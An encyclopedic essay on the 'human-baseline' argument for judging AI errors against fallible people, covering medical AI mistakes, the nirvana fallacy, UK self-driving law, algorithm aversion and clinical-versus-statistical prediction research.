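# The human-baseline objection: judging error-prone AI against error-prone people

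## The warning about brittle AI and the reply that people err too

The human-baseline objection is that AI systems should be compared with the fallible people who would otherwise decide, not with perfection. Its defenders are replying to people who warn against handing decisions to AI because AI systems make mistakes. They answer that doctors, judges, drivers and analysts make mistakes too. The dispute comes up whenever an institution considers using a machine for a judgment that a person used to make, such as reading a scan, setting bail or scoring a loan application.

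Radiology supplies a typical exchange. In 2024 Google published a paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, and listed abnormalities that radiologists had missed and the AI had caught. One of them was an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia". No such part of the brain exists. The model had fused the basal ganglia, which help with movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. After the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error, as The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) recounts, a Google spokesperson replied that the system "did spot a missed pathology" and had only put the wrong term to it. The implied comparison is with the radiologists, who had missed the stroke altogether. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital system Providence, told the same outlet that AI needs "a way higher bar of error than a human". (The paper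 had more than 50 authors, none of whom caught the mistake, which is a point of sorts for Google's side.)

### Error rates, brittleness, bias and noise

The two sides often talk about different features of error. An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong, or the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as a mile driven. Critics tend to worry more about brittleness, which means that a system performs well on familiar cases but fails sharply, often without warning, on slightly different ones. Judy Gichoya, who teaches radiology at Emory University, saw this with MedGemma, a later Google model. She showed it a patient's rib X-ray, gave the patient's age and sex, and asked what was in the image, and the model diagnosed the problem correctly. When the question left out those details, the output for the same X-ray described a normal adult chest and contained nothing that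 would have alerted a reader to the mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes a description of such systems as "plausibility engines", because their makers optimize for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

A system with a low error rate can still be brittle. It might get 99 cases in 100 right but fail on one that any competent person would have got right.

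Defenders of the human baseline describe human error in terms of bias, which is error that leans one way on average, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The economics blog Conversable Economist, summarizing an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, illustrates bias with a doctor who is swayed too much by a recent case that seems similar, and noise with a decision-maker who applies a rule differently before and after lunch. Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise but not a bias they share.

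Older algorithms, at least, seem to produce little noise. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe a "locked" algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* It grades knee arthritis and gives the same result for the same X-ray on day one and on day 100. Gichoya's X-ray example suggests that this advantage doesn't fully carry over to language models, whose answers can change with the wording of the question.

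In an invented hospital example, 100 hospitals each scan one patient with the same rare finding. A clinician misses the finding with probability 10%, and an AI system misses it with probability 5%. On average, clinicians would miss it in 10 of the 100 patients and the AI would miss it in 5. Refusing the AI because of its errors would therefore lead to 5 more missed patients on average.

The 10% error rate for people is plausible. Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 3–6% on general X-ray examinations, and of 10–14% on a yes-or-no reading of knee arthritis judged against experts' readings. The 5% for AI favors the objection more. The Copenhagen algorithm had an error rate of 13% when researchers tested it on outside data, about the same as the human readers, and a local expert thought it misclassified the first patient it handled in the clinic.

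### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. The people who now decide err at a substantial rate.
2. The AI errs less on the same cases.
3. An AI error is no worse than a human one, so it is fair to compare the two rates directly.
4. Without the AI, unaided people would decide.
5. Outcomes are what matters.

Therefore the AI's errors alone are no reason to refuse it.

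The conclusion is narrow enough that a hospital could accept it and still turn the AI down over price or patient privacy. Premise 1 also gives the conclusion less support than its place at the top suggests, because people can err often even when switching would help only a little. Sunstein reports that in the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas are right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%. The clinicians are wrong in about a third of cases, but switching to the formulas would eliminate only a modest share of those errors.

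Most serious counter-replies attack only one or two of the premises. Critics who say that nobody knows how often an AI system errs in real use dispute premise 2, since an error rate measured on a test set may not hold in the clinic. People who ask whether the standard should be an exhausted trainee's performance or a top specialist's question both premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 draws the most objections. If 100 hospitals all bought the same software, it could make the same mistakes at all of them at once, whereas 100 clinicians mostly err independently. Machine errors may also be so unlike human ones that the usual safeguards don't catch them. Premise 4 fails wherever the realistic alternative is a doctor working with an AI. Those who object that nobody answers for a machine's mistake deny premise 5, because they think a patient can legitimately complain about who made the decision even if fewer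 patients are harmed.

Some defenders volunteer doubts about premise 3. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models hallucinate (confidently assert falsehoods) less than people do, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". The first half of his remark is premise 2, and the second half is a reason to doubt that the two rates measure the same kind of harm.

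### The nirvana fallacy

The idea behind the objection is older than the AI debate. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized colleagues who found a gap between a real institution and an ideal one and concluded that the real one was inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach, and economists now usually call it the nirvana fallacy. He proposed comparing real institutions with each other instead. He was responding to a paper in which Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms underinvest in invention, so government or some other non-profit body should pay for it. Demsetz complained that Arrow had not examined the government as carefully as the firms. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second.

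Demsetz named that mistake "the grass is always greener" and described two more that the nirvana approach is prone to. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore the cost of closing the gap with the ideal. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because extracting it costs more than the ore is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. The "people could be different" fallacy is to compare real arrangements with a world in which people behave better than they do.

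Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three in proposals for regulating AI. Commentators repeat the skating judge's mistake when they demand human oversight because AI is unreliable, without checking whether the overseers would improve the result. Zhang's example of the free lunch is Article 4 of China's interim rules on generative AI, which he reads as setting a zero-risk standard and so pushing companies to build chatbots that refuse to answer. He argues that proposals to require language models to tell the truth assume a world in which people never speak carelessly.

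Zhang is right that zero risk is a poor standard, and writers who favour regulation agree. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper, accepts that governance can at best reduce risk and that activities involving autonomous AI will probably never be free of it.

The fallacy is narrower than people who invoke it sometimes suppose, though. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints, Demsetz allows an analyst to use an ideal as a yardstick, provided the analyst compares every practical alternative with it. So it is good practice to report that the AI will miss 5 patients, but wrong to infer from that figure alone that clinicians should read the scans.

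Someone who lists the failings of doctors and judges and concludes that an algorithm should replace them makes the skating judge's mistake in the other direction, because they have examined only the people. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) calls this the "Awful Human Argument" and rejects it. Evidence for premise 1 doesn't establish premise 2, which needs its own evidence for each task.

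### Does anyone demand perfection?

The charge of nirvana thinking is fair only against critics who demand perfection from AI, as some people do. A nurse interviewed for *Perspectives on AI-Driven Nursing Science Among Nursing Professionals from China* said that a diagnostic model "ought to be 100% right", and that 99.9% would still leave room for error. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study from Sweden, most participants expected the technology to make no mistakes but forgave radiologists' mistakes because humans err.

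Larger surveys have produced different results. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of credit default, reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour. Respondents guessed that about one algorithmic decision in four was wrong, and few believed that algorithms or experts were perfect. They wanted far fewer errors than they expected, but they were not consistently harder on algorithms than on human experts. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with this eye condition cared mainly about the error rate and whether someone or something checked the result, and much less about whether a person or an AI made the decision.

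When people hold AI to a stricter standard than humans, they usually still demand far less than perfection. Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff at a radiology department's morning conference how often people, and then how often AI models, may err when they report on knee arthritis. The 44 whose answers counted would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. That is a small group at one hospital, and answering both questions in a row may have led them to contrast the two. In the German survey, each respondent was asked about either algorithms or experts, except in the credit questions. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those they invited. Just over half wanted diagnostic AI to equal or beat the best dermatologist, which is a very demanding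 baseline but still a human one.

The objection is aimed at a demand for perfection, so it does not address many people who worry about AI errors. A stricter standard for machines may be prejudice, or there may be a reason for it. Two of the Swedish women offered a reason, saying that an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic, while a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. That is an argument against premise 3, and citing Demsetz does not answer it.

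### The modest claim and the strong one

Some defenders of the human baseline claim only that an AI should be compared with the real alternative, while others make the stronger claim that if the AI makes fewer errors, that is enough to justify deploying it.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) give the clearest scholarly statement of the modest version in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. They write that the question for public administration is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones", where a human algorithm is an existing procedure that people carry out. They want officials to proceed case by case and look for demonstrable improvements over the status quo. In a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they add that officials need not guarantee perfection. The comparison does not favour AI in advance and may well go against it.

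Popular writers make the reply more bluntly, though not always more strongly. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, starts from a chatbot's failure to count the b's in "blueberry". He replies that human judgment is noisy: a security expert who assesses the same target ten times over a few months will produce ten rather different reports. His argument is about how to judge AI and doesn't address when to deploy it. McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, proposes the "Best Available Human Option" as the benchmark, meaning the best person one could actually get with the time and money available. But in air safety, nuclear power and criminal sentencing, he wants layers of checks and results as close to perfect as possible.

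The psychologist Michael Inzlicht comes closest to the strong version. *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* compares predictive AI with the messy systems already in use and concludes that it usually does better. Inzlicht adds that researchers can find and repair a biased algorithm, as they did with one that underestimated the health needs of Black patients, and doubts that anyone could do the same with a biased person. Yet even he wants rigorous tests to show that each system improves on current practice. The pure strong version is hard to find in print. It appears mostly in conversation, when someone says "people make mistakes too" and treats the matter as closed.

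Institutions that try to apply the comparison soon find they need more than one number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examines an AI system that helps officials evaluate bids for contracts. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% with two human reviewers and 2.8% with one human and one AI, so the new process passes a "no worse than" test by 0.2 percentage points. The argument also sets a tolerance in advance, requiring the inconsistency that the AI reviewer introduces to stay below 5%. But inconsistency measures noise, and two reviewers who share a bias will agree closely. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the accuracy rules in the European Union's AI Act, calls comparison with the existing procedure the easy option. The right level of accuracy for the AI may be lower than the old procedure's, or higher if, for example, people cannot contest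 the AI's decisions.

The best argument against the strong version starts from the premise that the AI does reduce errors. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, imagine clinicians who look for cancer with or without an AI's help. In their illustration, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians miss 55 of these cancers without the AI and 40 with it. The AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would have missed, but also to miss 10 they would have found, for a net gain of 15. Lehner and Yeo call harmful changes like those 10 new misses "counterfactual misses".

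Lehner and Yeo then ask what the hospital stands to gain or lose. Judged on diagnoses alone, using the AI scores 0.40 on their scale and not using it scores 0.18. But a missed cancer tends to set off a review, which may conclude that the clinician would have caught it unaided and lead to a malpractice suit. Hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so the 25 extra finds bring the hospital little credit. They assume that reviews expose 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and 1% of those found because of it, and they attach a heavy penalty to each exposed miss. The score for using the AI then falls to 0.15, below the score for not using it.

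Lehner and Yeo stress that the numbers are invented, and a defender of premise 5 can reasonably reply that if patients do better and the hospital does worse, the hospital's incentives need fixing. That reply addresses the hospital's losses, but it does less to address the 10 patients whose cancers an unaided clinician would have found. The hospital example contains such patients too. If the AI's misses are independent of the clinicians', switching to the AI catches an average of 9.5 patients whom a clinician would have missed and misses 4.5 whom a clinician would have caught. The modest version leaves open whether that exchange is acceptable, while the strong version treats the drop from 10 misses to 5 as enough to justify it.

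## Which people, working under which conditions, set the standard

The clinicians' 10% miss rate in the hospital example is an average, so whether the AI does better can depend on which clinicians it is compared with. Suppose half the clinicians are careful and miss the finding 4% of the time, while the other half are rushed and miss it 16% of the time. The AI, at 5%, misses the finding half as often as the average clinician but slightly more often than the careful ones.

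Suppose a hospital has two clinicians read every scan separately and acts if either of them spots the finding. If their misses are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time (10% × 10%), and the AI will miss five times as many. Real pairs probably do worse than 1%, because a faint finding is hard for everybody to see. But the pair would miss more than the AI only if the second reader missed more than half of what the first one missed. Double reading also takes twice as much of the clinicians' time, and either reader can raise a false alarm. Whether the AI would reduce misses therefore depends on how the hospital reads scans now.

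### What "human level" can mean

Researchers compare AI systems with very different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each, because low scores often reflected a lack of effort. It calls this standard the average engaged human, but it is well above the average of the attempts collected, since roughly four in five scored no higher.

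*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, sets an even higher standard. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. Because this baseline combines the best work of different people, an AI could fall short of it and still do better overall than every expert who took part.

An institution can also outperform the people who work in it. A defendant can appeal against a judge's ruling and a patient can ask for a second opinion, so the errors that matter most are those that survive such checks. Anyone who compares an AI with a lone judge or doctor leaves the checks out. (An institution could put similar checks around the AI, of course, and then the fair comparison is between two whole procedures.)

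The right human baseline depends on the decision. A laboratory that wants to know whether AI can replace its top researchers needs to compare it with the best expert, while a hospital deciding who should read tonight's scans needs to compare it with the people on duty.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and AI should judge the same cases with the same information, tools and time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also calls for identical instructions and answer formats. *TasteVal* paid each of its 24 experts to spend 4–16 hours reading up on the field, then gave them the same computing budget, deadline and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because those were the skills being compared.

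Equal conditions can still be unrealistic. A tester comparing raw ability might reasonably take textbooks away from the doctors. But a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI wants to know how well its doctors do with textbooks and colleagues available, since that is how they will work without the AI.

Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the right answers. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that specialists still debate the X-ray criteria for knee arthritis and experts can read the same image differently. They ask whether anyone can derive an error rate from questionable criteria. If the experts' readings define the right answers, then when an AI correctly detects something the experts missed, it counts as an error.

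Chance can also affect the comparison. Suppose testers show 100 scans with the rare finding to clinicians, who miss 10, and to the AI, which misses 5. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have shifted a result, runs from about 5% to 18% for the clinicians and from about 2% to 11% for the AI. These intervals overlap so much that the AI's lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 scans and the same miss rates, they narrow to about 8–12% and 4–6.5%, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. The number of clinicians matters as well, because one clinician's results, even on all 1,000 scans, don't show how well other clinicians would do.

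Published comparisons often rely on weak human baselines. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist from measurement theory and used it to review 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The main shortcomings they found were that the methods were not rigorous enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, and that researchers did not document them well enough. They raise these problems in response to frequent claims of "super-human" performance, which may still be true but which a weak baseline cannot establish.

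McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They note that a developer may report a score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Their standard asks developers to report who the participants were, how they were recruited, how they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what the testers did to get the participants' best performance. Comparing a model with people who perform poorly makes it look more dangerous in these tests, and more useful when the comparison is part of a case for deployment.

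### Microsoft's diagnostic study

A Microsoft study shows how much these details matter. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company's announcement, reported that an AI system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A physician or an AI system started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate AI model with the full case file supplied the answers, and another marked the final diagnosis. Microsoft's system, in its most accurate configuration, got 85.5% of the cases right. The 21 physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged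 19.9%.

Both sides got the same opening information and the same source of answers, and the physicians had no limit on time or tests. But the researchers told them not to use search engines, AI models or other online sources, because the cases are published online and a search might have turned up the diagnosis. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that this took away textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which are central to how doctors work. They add that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

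Their complaint about sample size is the weaker of the two. The 21 physicians produced 764 diagnoses, and the best physician got only 41% right, so luck in which physicians signed up can hardly explain a gap of 65 percentage points. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases and the AI's headline score covers all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

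The complaint about working conditions is harder to answer, because the study did not measure how much books and colleagues would have helped. The physicians were also all generalists, who in practice might refer many of these patients to specialists, and the journal selects its cases partly for their difficulty. The researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to rush. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

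In Microsoft's system, one language model played a team of five doctors, including one who kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses and one who argued against the leading one. The most accurate version ran several of these panels and used a further panel to choose the final answer. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. The simulated team explains little of the gap, though, because OpenAI's o3, the underlying model, scored 78.6% without it.

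The study is good evidence that the AI outperforms a generalist working alone on hard cases. Nori and colleagues mention remote and poorly resourced clinics, where such a doctor may well be the real alternative. The study does not prove premise 2 for a large hospital. None of the patients was healthy, so the researchers also could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people, an error any hospital would care about.

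### The careful and competent driver

British legislators have had to write a human baseline into law. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, considered three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a later consultation paper from the Department for Transport, reports that everyone who responded to the Commissions' consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but that opinions differed beyond that.

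Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the UK government to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the vehicles than without them. Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can travel "to an acceptably safe standard" with nobody watching the road. These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed rules.

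Driverless vehicles can meet one aim without meeting the other, because one uses a type of driver as the baseline and the other uses whatever would happen without the vehicles. If driverless taxis drew passengers away from buses, they could match a careful driver and still make travel more dangerous. Similarly, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that the human driver is too low a standard, in response to a study that found fewer crashes among Waymo's driverless taxis than among human drivers. It cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

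A careful and competent driver is better than the average one. The Department for Transport explains that average drivers include skilled people who are sometimes careless, and people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Its draft principles would therefore limit comparisons to data that adequately represent unimpaired, attentive British drivers who follow the rules. In public workshops the department commissioned, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was above average, though many still found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

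The department proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and adapt to the weather. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to provide enough data and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

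Behaviour has the advantage that officials can test it before they authorise a vehicle. The department expects good behaviour to produce fewer crashes, which is a reasonable assumption for people. That assumption is less reliable for a brittle system, which could drive flawlessly in every test and then fail in a situation that a human examiner would never think to include.

The Act also settles who is responsible for the driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a person using ordinary driver assistance remains responsible throughout. Once a vehicle counts as self-driving, responsibility for how it drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation that regulators can penalise if the vehicle breaks traffic law. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way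 the vehicle drives itself but must still be fit to drive, stay awake, take over when the vehicle demands it, and see to things like insurance and children's seat belts. If a vehicle can travel without such a person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. So Parliament did not treat a good safety record as sufficient by itself, and anyone who relies on premise 5 alone would have to explain why Parliament should have done so.

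### How much better the AI must be

The British standard requires parity with a good driver, but many professionals want AI to do better than parity. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered eye doctors, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. Of those surveyed, 64.1% thought that AI used to screen for disease should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought the same of AI that advises specialists on a diagnosis. Some wanted AI to outperform the best specialist, including 30.9% of the radiologists and radiation oncologists when the AI gives advice. One reason to demand more of an adviser than of a screening tool is that a specialist gains little from advice that is no better than their own judgment.

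The Copenhagen radiology staff would accept an AI error rate about 60% as high as the one they would accept from people. By that standard, the AI in the hospital example could miss up to 6% of findings, so it passes with a miss rate of 5%. A specialist who insists that the AI outperform the best clinician would reject it if that clinician misses only 2%, even though most patients will never see the best clinician.

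Lenskjold and colleagues also suggest that a slightly less accurate AI might be worth having if it eases a shortage of radiologists. They conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments. This makes sense where patients would otherwise wait months for a reading, because the delay also harms them and a comparison of error rates doesn't count that harm.

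People's survey answers may not predict which errors they will tolerate at work. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists and radiographers preferred false alarms to missed cancers and predicted that they would tolerate some. After using the software, few found its level of false alarms acceptable.

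### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see a machine make mistakes. Participants had to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first experiment, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. Before betting, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

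Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better forecaster. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business-school task, and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passenger numbers. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the person.

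Pride in their own judgment may be part of the explanation, since people were readier to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. But the effect also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger. It also cost people money, since participants in the first experiment would have earned an average of $1.78 by following the model and $1.38 by following their own forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

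*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which summarizes the literature, reports that people prefer algorithms in some contexts and dislike them in others, and that aversion is often stronger among experts. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, a military education made little difference. Members of the public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point 44.4%. These figures include failures for any reason, so some may reflect plain error rather than aversion.

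*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out that researchers use "algorithm aversion" in two ways. Some apply it only when a person rejects an algorithm that is recognizably better, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms. Rejecting a recognizably better algorithm looks like a mistake, but disapproval in the broader sense may be a reasonable response to not knowing whether the algorithm is better.

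### Is a stricter standard irrational?

The argument against a stricter standard is that people are harmed while they wait for a system that meets it. If the 100 hospitals refuse the AI that misses 5% and wait for one that misses only 2%, more patients go undiagnosed until it arrives. The Department for Transport likewise warns that holding cars to a standard above "careful and competent" would delay deployment and the safety benefits it expects. Manufacturers told the department that nobody has defined such a standard in a measurable form. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up money to avoid using a model, even though many of them had just seen it outperform a person.

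Those participants had unusually good evidence, though, because they saw the model's forecasts next to the right answers, on the same kind of case they were about to bet on. A hospital with a new AI often has much less evidence, so one visible mistake can be informative. Suppose the Copenhagen staff had thought their algorithm equally likely to err on 5% of patients or on 30%. A mistake on the first patient is six times as likely at the higher rate, so they should have moved to odds of six to one in favour of that rate. One mistake by a colleague of ten years would barely change their opinion, because they already know that colleague's work. They would then lose confidence faster in the algorithm simply because they know less about it.

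Uncertain measurements can also justify a margin. If the AI's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, a hospital that wants to be confident of an improvement needs either a lead of more than 5 points or a larger test.

Some people who responded to the British government argued for a stricter standard on different grounds, saying that parity with a careful driver is unambitious given what the vehicles can do. We tolerate tired drivers partly because nobody knows how to stop people getting tired. Manufacturers can often overcome such limitations in a vehicle, but a law that requires only parity gives them less reason to try. The department also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase support for the vehicles. If more people then chose to use them, a stricter standard might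 prevent more deaths than a lenient one, despite the delay.

These arguments justify different margins. A margin for uncertainty should shrink as a hospital collects results from its own patients. But a more precise estimate of the average error rate won't remove the worry that one flaw could cause the same miss at 100 hospitals. A flat rule that AI must make half as many errors as people is much harder to defend if it isn't based on a particular risk, because it harms the patients whose findings the AI would have caught.

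## Doctors and analysts compared with algorithms

The oldest evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from psychologists' comparisons of experts with formulas. Psychologists disagreed about whether an expert in their field or a formula better predicts how someone will do at university, on parole or in treatment when both have the same facts, such as the person's test scores, age and criminal record. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book on the question, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies that had tested it, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the psychologist.

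Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical and mechanical methods of prediction. A person using the clinical method thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so everyone who uses it on the same facts gets the same answer. Both methods combine facts that somebody has already gathered. Those facts can include a clinician's rating of a patient in an interview, so even if the equation predicts more accurately than clinicians do, it doesn't follow that a clinic could do without them.

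*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's question, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which people and a mechanical procedure had predicted the same thing. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in only 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

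Grove and Meehl counted eight studies that clearly favoured the clinicians. They attributed these results partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

### Why a formula can beat an expert

An expert knows what the facts of a case mean and can notice others that a formula ignores. But a formula that computes a weighted sum of a few facts has the considerable advantage of consistency, because it gives each fact the same weight in the last case of the day as in the first.

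The psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated that advantage in a 1970 paper, *Man versus model of man*. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments. The equation contained no information that the clinician lacked, and it reproduced the clinician's misconceptions along with the good sense. But because it applied the clinician's own policy the same way in every case, it was still usually slightly more accurate than the clinician.

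Professionals can disagree widely about the same case. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which several professionals separately judged the same realistic cases and the company measured how far they disagreed. Executives had expected two underwriters setting a premium for the same customer to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, the gap between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43%.

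An auditor doesn't need to know the right premium to conclude that something is wrong, because two quotes that far apart can't both be right. If the right answer is known, there is a simple relation between the two kinds of error. For repeated judgments of one case,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the gap between the average judgment and the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, a measure of their spread. Suppose the right premium is $10,000 and the underwriters' quotes average $10,300 with a standard deviation of $400. Their typical error is then $500, since 300² + 400² = 500². A formula that always quotes $10,400 is more biased than the underwriters, but its error is only $400. Consistency can't rescue a formula whose bias is bad enough, of course. One that always quotes $10,600 would do worse than the underwriters, and would do so every time.

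Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation may predict with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will predict otherwise. This is a small example of brittleness, since the formula cannot account for a fact that nobody built into it. Experts who overruled formulas only for real exceptions like this would beat them whenever they had extra information, but in practice they seem to see too many exceptions. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the formulas when the available facts included an interview, where one would expect a perceptive person to do well.

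### The size of the gain

The improvement is usually modest. In Sunstein's median figures, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, so switching to the formula removes about one error in six. The same proportional improvement would lower the clinicians' 10% miss rate in the hospital example to about 8.4%. The example assumes a drop to 5%, which is a much bigger gain than one would expect from this literature. According to Conversable Economist, Sunstein answers that a slight gain in accuracy can still prevent many deaths when a health service applies it to a very large population.

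Some outcomes are hard to predict from the available facts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received detailed records on thousands of families with unmarried parents, covering the children from birth to age nine, and tried to predict how the families were faring when the children were 15. No team predicted well. The teams barely beat chance on single events, such as whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. A social worker who often guesses wrong about such families may be doing about as well as anyone could.

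These older studies also tested older tools, mostly short equations whose weights anyone could inspect, like many of the risk scores that courts use. The studies give a reason to expect a consistent procedure to beat an inconsistent person, but they can't establish that a modern AI system, which reads the raw scan itself and can fail in far more ways, will do the same.

### How often doctors misdiagnose

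A doctor's mistakes are harder to count than a formula's, because someone has to review the records later and decide whether the doctor should have known better. Singh, Meyer and Thomas, in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014), combined three studies of this kind and estimated that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Auerbach and colleagues studied much sicker patients in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (2024). They reviewed 2,428 records from 29 American hospitals, found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%, and judged that most of those errors had contributed to harm.

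The two figures differ mainly because they cover different kinds of patients. Reviewers who know that a patient died may also notice warning signs that were faint at the time, which would inflate the hospital figure.

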